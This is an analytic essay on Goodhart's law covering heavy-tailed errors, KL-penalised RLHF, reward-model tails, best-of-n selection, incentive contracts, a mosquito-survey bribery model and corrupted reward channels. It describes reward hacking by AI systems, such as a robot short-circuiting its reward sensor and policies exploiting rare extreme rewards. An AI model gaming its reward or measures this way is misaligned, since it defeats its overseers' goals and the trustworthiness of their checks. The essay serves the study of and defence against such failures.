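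Even when errors have light tails, the goal can also stall if the error depends on the true value V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives another example, in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then go to middling options with lucky errors, so the average V of the selected options levels off as selection gets stronger. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it should be 1, because a normal error still favours the upper end of the middle range.

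A review under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that independence is implausible. According to the reviewer, people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in ordinary situations behaves differently elsewhere, and the reviewer doubts that such failures resemble independent noise. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with many more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, an expert's rating of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation.

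The objection is right about these cases, which are closer to extremal Goodhart than to regressional. Thomas and Kwa concede much of it in their post. They expect ambitious plans to have both more variable effects and larger rating errors, although some excellent plans, such as formal proofs, may be easier to check. The independent case is still a useful comparison, because noise can mislead in the fewest ways there and a heavy tail alone still makes selection useless. The objection weakens the hopeful theorem more, since light-tailed error guarantees progress only if it is independent of the goal.

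### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

An exponential error produces El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak law. If the error averages 0.1 and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the correlation between score and goal in a small enough top group is exactly zero, and the average goal stops rising at about 0.9.

A power-law error makes that correlation negative, which is the strong law. If the error's density is proportional to 1/x^β, an error larger than x exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so when it does reach it, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore belong to slightly worse options than the scores just above the threshold.

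El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the correlation across all options, the smallest fraction one can safely select is about √(1/ρ² − 1). They calculate this as the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is too strict if the aim is a high average goal. In the power-law example above, with a correlation of 0.96, following it would mean stopping at the top 30%, where the average goal is 0.84, but the average keeps rising to 0.92 at the top 7%. One reason is that the derivation overestimates the variance of an evenly spread goal, which is 1/12. The rule also applies only to power-law errors and bounded goals. With normal errors, stricter selection helps at every correlation above zero.

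If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the error's tail is lighter, the correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers approaches 1, so the measure tracks the goal better as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, but this can require very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots, the goal starts to fall only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

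They also tried log-normal errors with a bounded goal. Numerically, the average goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers this case because log-normal errors are subexponential, so any second rise must end with the goal falling back to the average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and redefined the terms. Their definitions depend mainly on the goal itself. In the benign case the correlation among top scorers vanishes but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The same situation can therefore have different names in different papers:

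| Situation | What happens to the goal | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Thomas and Kwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal goal and error | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign | Not catastrophic |
| Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error | Stalls above the average | Weak | Weak | No label |
| Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic |
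| Exponential goal, large errors mostly in bad options | Falls to its minimum | Not studied | Strong | No label |

Majka and El-Mhamdi's "weak" covers both a goal that stalls near its maximum and one that falls all the way back to the average.

For jointly normal goal and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi allow a covariance c between them. If a is the variance of the goal and b that of the error, the average goal above a high threshold t is about

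t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign outcome as long as a exceeds b. The numerator a + c is the covariance between goal and score, so the goal rises under selection whenever the two are positively correlated beforehand. The numerator can be negative if the error varies more than the goal and has a strong negative correlation with it. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, each extra point of score goes with a loss of one-sixth of a point in the goal, even though the tails are as light as in any normal example.

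In their second case, large errors are concentrated in bad options. The goal is exponential with an average of 1, and the error follows a power law overall but tends to be larger when the goal is small. The average goal above a threshold t falls roughly as 1/t^(b−1), where b now describes the error's tail (a larger b means a lighter tail). Majka and El-Mhamdi point out the surprising result that lighter tails make the goal fall faster. This is true for a given threshold, but a lighter tail also leaves fewer options above it, so the difference disappears when the same fraction of options is selected. If the smallest possible error is 1, the top millionth of options has an average goal of about one-millionth whether b is 3 or 4.

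### Why a penalty on distance can fail

AI developers have tried to limit such damage in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers from a language model, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The reward is the measured score U, and V is how good the answers really are. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version they started with. Training then maximises

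E[U] − β · KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Q(x) is the base model's probability of giving answer x, P(x) is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. A model that gives only the best-scoring 1% of the base model's answers has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

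When the errors are light-tailed, the penalty works well. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(U/β) and rescales, and

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent, the first factor alone determines the new distribution of V. For a standard normal goal, the new average is 1/β whatever the error looks like. With β = 0.5, the average goal is 2 with or without the counting blunders, although nearly every chosen answer would contain one. The blunders only raise the KL divergence from 2 nats to 6.6, so here the error only wastes effort. A shortlist does worse because it treats all answers above the threshold alike, while exponential weighting still gives more weight to the better of two answers with blunders.

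This argument works only if the average of exp(X/β) is finite. For a heavy-tailed error it is infinite at every β, and the penalty no longer limits the average reward. Suppose rewards under the base model exceed t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1. A trained model could give answers with rewards above 1,000 a total probability of 1% and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 15, and its KL divergence from the base model would be 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers with rewards above a million a total probability of one in 100,000, its average reward would rise by the same amount, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normal with standard deviation 1, an increase of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

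Kwa and colleagues proved that, for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays as close to zero as one likes. The proof does not assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the goal has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, and the trained model is no more useful than the base model.

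They don't claim that training always ends this way. Such policies are only one family of high-scoring solutions, and in practice reward and divergence may both grow large, so the goal could rise too. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. In their rough picture, the model can then change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives an answer with a huge error, and the size of that error. When these errors already make the average reward high, the model loses little reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

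### How heavy the tails of reward models are

To find out whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly the largest values in a sample thin out.

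The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal, as did Starling's rewards for text from the chat model. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results from the chat model's text because a sensible base model does not write random tokens.

Samples of this size contain few extreme cases, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The highest-rated sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and the chat model would almost never have produced it. A policy that gave this sequence as its answer 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. Selecting the best of about 600,000 answers would result in the same divergence.

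This is fairly good evidence that these two models lack the enormous rewards, reachable with only a small change in policy, that the theorem requires. But the models are old and small, and a sample of 30,000 answers has only about a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once per million answers. The search tried a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, while the theorems for independent errors concern the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues think the error is unlikely to be heavy-tailed if the reward is light-tailed.

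Their finding does not explain an earlier result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, that optimising small reward models too hard makes answers worse. With light tails and independent errors, this should not happen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. If so, heavy tails are not the main reason that RLHF fails, and the KL penalty alone does not explain why it usually works.

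*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers that the trained model has made far more likely. The order-2 version is log Σ P(x)²/Q(x). It is about 11.5 and 18.4 for the two policies above, so the rarer and more extreme policy gets a larger penalty, rather than a smaller one as it did under KL.

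Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average reward can rise if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties limited reward inflation better than KL did and kept rewards closer to a more trusted reward. But the theorem does not guarantee that the goal improves.

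Another approach is to change the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports fine-tuning a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. Adding a KL penalty during training made results much better with the ordinary reward model but worse with the pessimistic one. This fits the view that the penalty compensates for overestimates and hinders training once they are gone.

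### Capping scores and selecting less hard

One defence against huge errors is to cap the scores, so that any score above a ceiling counts as equal to the ceiling. If the agency just wants a winner, a cap only creates ties, and picking at random among the tied programmes is the same as using a shortlist. In the blunder example, a cap of 1.7 gives an average goal of about 1.7, but a cap of 5 gives an average of almost zero.

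Throwing out implausible scores works better. An agency that ignores all scores above 5 and picks the highest remaining one from 200 candidates gets a programme worth about 2.7, compared with 0.8 if it trusts every score. But it has to be sure that no real programme is worth more than 5. If true values are heavy-tailed too, this rule discards the best programmes along with the large errors.

Caps help more in training, where a single enormous reward can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The cap has to apply to each reward separately. If developers cap only the average, a policy can still reach the cap through a few extreme rewards while staying close to the base model and being about as useful. Capping can also distort the goal. Programs that learn Atari games do well with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1,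 but clipped rewards would give a stock-trading program no extra incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

The other defence is to select less hard. The usual selection method for language models is best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest measured reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking here as the existence of a threshold beyond which more selection lowers the true reward while the measured reward keeps rising. A milder method, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n answers at random, with each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). A large λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n.

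In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) vary how strongly they favour high-reward answers from question to question. Exponential weights strongly favour outliers. With λ = 1, an answer with a reward of 10 is about 8,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a reward of 1, compared with ten times under weights proportional to the reward. Hsu and colleagues use the Hill estimator to estimate the tail of the rewards for each question, then use weights closer to exponential when the tail is light and closer to proportional when it is heavy. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests across a range of models.

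Hsu and colleagues, however, use "heavy tail" differently from Thomas and Kwa. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy if many answers score near the maximum. A reward with one extreme outlier per million answers would not count as heavy-tailed in this sense. Their results therefore support adapting the selection to the rewards, but don't test the theorem about rare, enormous errors.

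The shape of the reward distribution can also mislead, because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Taking the logarithm of every reward would turn many heavy tails into light ones without changing which answer wins. *Whether or Where?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each answer's rank with its true quality. This comparison shows whether the top-ranked answers are still good and how large a selection budget is worth using. It requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which is easy to get for mathematics problems but hard for most other questions.

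Without such a sample, nobody knows how much optimisation is too much. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't find that point in advance, that a negative relation between score and goal is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The first claim is persuasive, because almost any advance test would miss one-in-a-million blunders. The second goes further than the theorems. A heavy-tailed independent error only returns the goal to its average, and a worse result requires the largest errors to favour bad options. Whether they usually do is an empirical question.

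Limits also make the result worse when the errors are harmless. In the earlier example with normal errors twice as large as the differences between programmes, the best-looking of 1,000 programmes was worth 1.4 on average, while a random pick from the top 5% would be worth 0.9.

A second measurement can reduce the need for this sacrifice if its errors are independent of the first's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against averaging several measures, because the average has as heavy a tail as the worst of them. Suppose the agency counts every programme three times, with a 1% chance of a blunder each time. A shortlist of programmes whose average score exceeds 3 has an average goal of about 0.8, because a single blunder among the three counts still adds 3.3 to the average score. If the agency uses the median score instead, blunders matter only when at least two counts go wrong, which happens to about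 3 programmes in 10,000. The shortlist's average goal is then 2.7.

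## Errors the optimiser can cause

With bribery, the agency itself decides how large the error will be, whereas it could at most choose how to respond to the errors considered so far.

### Spraying and bribing

Suppose a region has 1,000 mosquitoes. The agency spends a units of money on spraying and b units on bribing the surveyors, and its superiors judge it only by the reported count, M. If N is the true count,

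N = 1000·exp(−a/10) and M = N − 5b.

One more unit of spraying removes about N/10 mosquitoes, while one more unit of bribery always takes 5 off the report. The agency therefore gets the lowest report by spraying until N/10 has fallen to 5, which happens at a = 10·ln 20, or about 30. By then 50 mosquitoes are left, and all further money goes to bribery:

| Budget | Spraying | Bribery | Reported count | True count | True count without bribery |
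|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 368 | 368 | 368 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 18 |

Raising the budget above 40 can't improve the agency's score any further, so the agency has no reason to spray more and the true count stays at 50.

Until the budget reaches 30, the score equals the goal exactly. Someone who tested the measure only on agencies with budgets below that would find a perfect correlation and no sign of what happens at larger budgets.

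If bribery becomes four times as effective, each unit takes 20 off the report, and the agency stops spraying at a = 16, when 200 mosquitoes remain. In general, it stops when the true count is ten times the number that one unit of bribery can hide, so an agency that is better at falsifying the report leaves more mosquitoes. If only spraying becomes twice as effective, the agency stops at 25 mosquitoes, and if both become twice as effective, it stops at 50 as before.

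The result also depends on what bribes can buy. If bribes hide a percentage of the mosquitoes instead of a fixed number, and a unit of bribery lowers the report by a larger percentage than a unit of spraying, the agency never sprays. But if the surveyors refuse to hide more than half of the mosquitoes, the true count is at most twice the reported one. Pushing the report towards zero then pushes the true count towards zero as well, and bribery only wastes money.

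### Why noise alone does not lead to bribery

Now let the surveyors also make random errors, n, whose distribution is the same whatever the agency does. The average report is

E[M] = N − 5b + E[n].

The last term is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest average report is the one that was best without noise. That plan stays best however the superiors turn reports into rewards, as long as a lower report never brings a smaller reward. This is because, for any given n, a plan with a lower N − 5b produces a lower report. If nobody can bribe the surveyors, the agency's best plan is to spend everything on spraying, no matter how noisy the counts are.

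Noise can still hide bribery. Suppose honest counts are typically off by 20 mosquitoes, and an inspector recounts the region. Two honest counts will typically differ by 28, so the inspector might investigate only gaps of more than 57, which is two standard deviations. If a report hid 50 mosquitoes, the gap would exceed that limit only about 40% of the time. If honest counts were typically off by 5, the inspector could set the limit at 14 and would almost always catch the same report. An agency that fears punishment may therefore bribe only when counts are noisy.

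The argument also fails if the agency can change the noise. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies somebody who can add random noise to their output at no cost and without changing its average. Suppose an official earns a bonus if the report is below 50, and the true count is 60. A careful survey, typically off by 2, gives the official almost no chance of the bonus, while a careless one, typically off by 20, gives a 31% chance. The official therefore prefers the worse survey, even though it is as likely to overcount as to undercount.

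Barron and colleagues propose paying officials in a way that makes such gambles unattractive. For an official who doesn't mind risk but can't be made to pay money back, the most profitable scheme is linear, so that each one-mosquito drop in the reported count earns the same amount. Extra noise then doesn't change the official's average pay.

### Noise and distortion in incentive pay

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent whose efforts it can observe only imperfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying rewards for AI as a closely related problem.

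Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume that pay rises in proportion to measured performance, at a rate α. Noise in the measure makes the agent's income uncertain. If the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to compensate for that uncertainty, at a cost of ½·r·α²·σ², where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal and that t units cost the agent t²/2. The agent then chooses t = α, and the best rate is

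α = 1/(1 + rσ²).

When rσ² = 1, the principal halves the rate and gets half the effort. Noise weakens the incentive, but all the effort still goes to the right task. If the agent doesn't mind risk, r is zero and noise causes no loss.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), the standard test is whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not consistently found this, and some have found that incentive pay is higher.

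Distortion is a separate problem, in which the measure rewards the wrong mix of efforts. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes every performance measure by these two properties, distortion and risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how they combine. Let the vector d list how much each task contributes to the goal, and let y list how much it contributes to the measure. If the tasks are independent and equally costly, the share of the ideal surplus that the best contract achieves is

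cos²β · 1/(1 + rσ²/|y|²),

where β is the angle between d and y. The first factor depends only on distortion. Noise enters only the second.

Bribery fits this formula as a task that raises the score but not the goal. Suppose an official can spray or falsify, both at the same cost, and both raise the score equally. Then d = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1), the angle is 45° and cos²β is one-half. The share of the ideal surplus is:

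| Noise (rσ²) | Measure nobody can falsify | Falsifiable measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

Perfect sensors bring the first measure to the ideal but leave the second at half the ideal. At every level of noise, the official spends half the total effort on falsifying, and half of the average score is false.

One result in the table also supports Worley. A falsifiable measure without noise gives the same surplus and the same best pay rate, one-half, as an honest measure with rσ² = 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom say in a footnote that one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best incentives exactly match those for random error. So a principal may be right to respond to both noise and manipulation by rewarding the score less strongly, although buying better sensors helps only with noise.

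Budde warns that the angle can be misleading when doing one task makes another easier or harder. In one example, two measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio, but only one is distorted. A sufficiently cautious agent still produces more surplus under the distorted measure, because the two tasks make each other easier, which reduces both the misdirection and the effective risk.

Distortion can also make any incentive harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home builder whose speed the owner can measure, but not their courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that effort is divided between speed and the other qualities. If the owner pays even a small bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed. So if the job is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured qualities, a fixed wage is the best contract,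 even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the owner can measure speed without error.

Opponents of paying teachers by test results make a similar argument about teaching to the test. Teachers can also falsify results. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

### Goals left out of the measure

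The builder's clock is accurate, but it leaves out part of what the owner wants. The model in the first reply to Worley, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), is about this kind of omission. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. In the model, there is no noise, resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

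Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes. This isn't necessarily bad, since the omitted attributes may matter little.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the danger with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 18. If the algorithm raises the two measured attributes together and, once it reaches the limit, lowers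 the other two together, the total first rises to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

The second theorem is that optimising any incomplete proxy can make the person arbitrarily worse off if two conditions hold. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each attribute yields diminishing returns on the resources it uses.

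Neth finds this theorem both too weak and too strong. It doesn't show that harm will occur, because the omitted attributes may be unable to fall that far. It also excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then lead to a worse world. The website meets this condition, because the highest possible total without any community well-being is 17.3, below the starting value of 18.

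The commenter who brought the model into the thread doubted that it was very relevant in practice, because many of the things people value rise and fall together. For example, a website with no diversity might lose its visitors and their revenue. The objection is reasonable for a moderately capable optimiser, but the commenter accepted that more capable ones could separate such goals more easily.

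Better sensors don't help here either, because the robot already measures the attributes in its proxy perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead suggest forbidding the robot to change the omitted attributes, or letting the person revise the proxy regularly. If both are possible, the person can repeatedly tell the robot to shift resources from the attribute that currently gives the least value for them to the one that gives the most. Under their assumptions this eventually reaches the best possible world, but the method assumes that the person can see the true state of all the attributes and knows how much each one matters.

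### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies measures that give the wrong value instead of leaving something out. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. In the paper's model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but in some states the program observes a different one. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and then receives the maximum reward. In another, a program in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

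"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a robot that gets a falsely high reward reading when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. According to the paper, this problem is harder than learning from noisy rewards because the observed reward may not be right even on average. The shower's false reading is a fixed error, so returning there doesn't correct it.

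If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, a program can't reliably learn which behaviour is best. Every world has a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, but corruption makes all the observations identical. The program must behave the same way in both, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a program gets than the best program that knows which world it is in. They prove that every program's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible program.

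The problem becomes much easier if at most q of the risky states are corrupt, the program can reach any state and stay there, and most states have a fairly high true reward. Even under these assumptions, a program that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, it loses an average of 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step.

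A program that tries to maximise the true reward and treats observations only as evidence can do just as badly. It can't tell which observations are false, so it may settle on a corrupt state that looks good. An honest agency would have the same problem if it had ten ways of spraying and knew that two might produce false counts, but not which two. The theorem is about the worst case, however, and doesn't show that such failures are common.

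A different assumption, that the score never differs from the true value by more than ε, would rule out these failures. The highest-scoring option would then have a true value at most 2ε below the best option's, because its score is at least as high and each score is off by at most ε. This is a precise version of the late commenter's claim that sensor error can do only bounded damage. Everitt and colleagues considered the assumption but did not use it, because all of their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is very high and there is little or no true reward.

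Everitt and colleagues offer a partial remedy for programs that can't get better information. The program picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this limits the average regret to about 0.06 per step, but the limit rises to 0.19 for 1% and 0.53 for 10%. Choosing at random helps because a program that seeks the highest reward tends to end up in corrupt states. They point out that it would not help if corruption affected states at random.

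### Does a wide definition of error save the claim?

Worley counted bribery as a source of error, along with faulty instruments. In the bribery model, noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for error to take over. If the surveyors count perfectly but take bribes, the agency stops spraying at 50 mosquitoes. If they count badly but nobody can bribe them, the agency keeps spraying and the true count falls towards zero as the budget grows.

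The late commenter was therefore right that better sensors affect the two kinds of error differently. The 50 mosquitoes that remain because of bribery don't depend on the noise, except that accurate counts make bribery easier to detect and so may deter it.

Worley's conclusion could still be right under the wide definition. Spraying achieves less as mosquitoes become rare, while each unit of bribery in the model keeps hiding the same number, so bribery eventually becomes the better investment, however weak it is. But if each unit hides only a tenth of a mosquito, the agency doesn't start bribing until a single mosquito is left, and few people would call that a failure. If the surveyors refuse to hide more than half the mosquitoes, the true count never stops falling.

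Whether error dominates therefore depends on how much the optimiser can increase it and how few resources that takes. The wide definition of error makes the claim that error takes over the goal more plausible, because it includes errors that can do so. But under that definition, the presence of noise alone no longer supports the claim.

### Audits and independent counts

Everitt and colleagues also show when a program can avoid being misled by corrupted rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts the shower's false reading. Some programs can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Such a program can work out all the true rewards if, for each state, it has either one source that it knows to be reliable or enough sources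 that the majority is always right, which means more than 2q sources when at most q of them are corrupt.

For the mosquito agency's superiors, this means either one survey team that nobody can bribe or three teams of which at most one takes bribes. The theorem requires honest sources to agree exactly, which real teams never do, but the superiors can use the median count. A single dishonest team can't push the median below the lower of the two honest counts.

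The guarantee fails if the agency can bribe any of the teams. To lower the median of three counts, it has to bribe two teams, so each unit of money hides 2.5 mosquitoes instead of 5, and the agency stops spraying at 25. The average works better here because each unit lowers it by only 1.7, and the agency stops at 17. The median is the better choice if at least two teams cannot be bribed, and the average is better if all three can.

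Audits can do more because they can carry penalties. Suppose an incorruptible auditor checks half of all reports and only corrects the false ones. A unit of bribery is then worth 2.5 mosquitoes on average, and the agency again stops at 25. If the auditor also penalises the agency, far fewer checks are enough. With a penalty of 20 mosquitoes on the score for every one hidden, checking one report in ten makes bribery a net loss from the first unit.

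Noise makes such penalties less fair. If honest counts typically differ by 28 and the auditor penalises every report that is lower than the recount, an honest agency will appear to hide 11 mosquitoes on average. With the same penalty, and if the auditor checks one report in ten, the agency loses about 22 points per report despite being honest. The auditor can avoid this by also giving credit when a report is higher than the recount, so that honest errors cancel over time. Better sensors help here because they reduce the number of recounts needed to tell bad luck from fraud.

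Recounting can't correct every error the agency causes. Suppose the traps stand at 10 of 100 possible sites. An agency that knows which 10 can spray only those, and an auditor who rechecks the same traps will confirm the low count. The auditor has to check sites that the agency can't predict. If the auditor draws 10 sites at random after the spraying, each site has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the agency does best by treating them all. The random draw adds noise to the count, but it removes the error that the agency could exploit.

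Even if three incorruptible teams count mosquitoes at random sites and agree on the number, their counts won't show whether the insecticide has killed the bees. Somebody has to pay for another measure to find that out. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* compares two ways of doing so: the principal either buys the extra information directly or leaves the task to a supervisor. If the agency could bribe the supervisor, the original problem would return.
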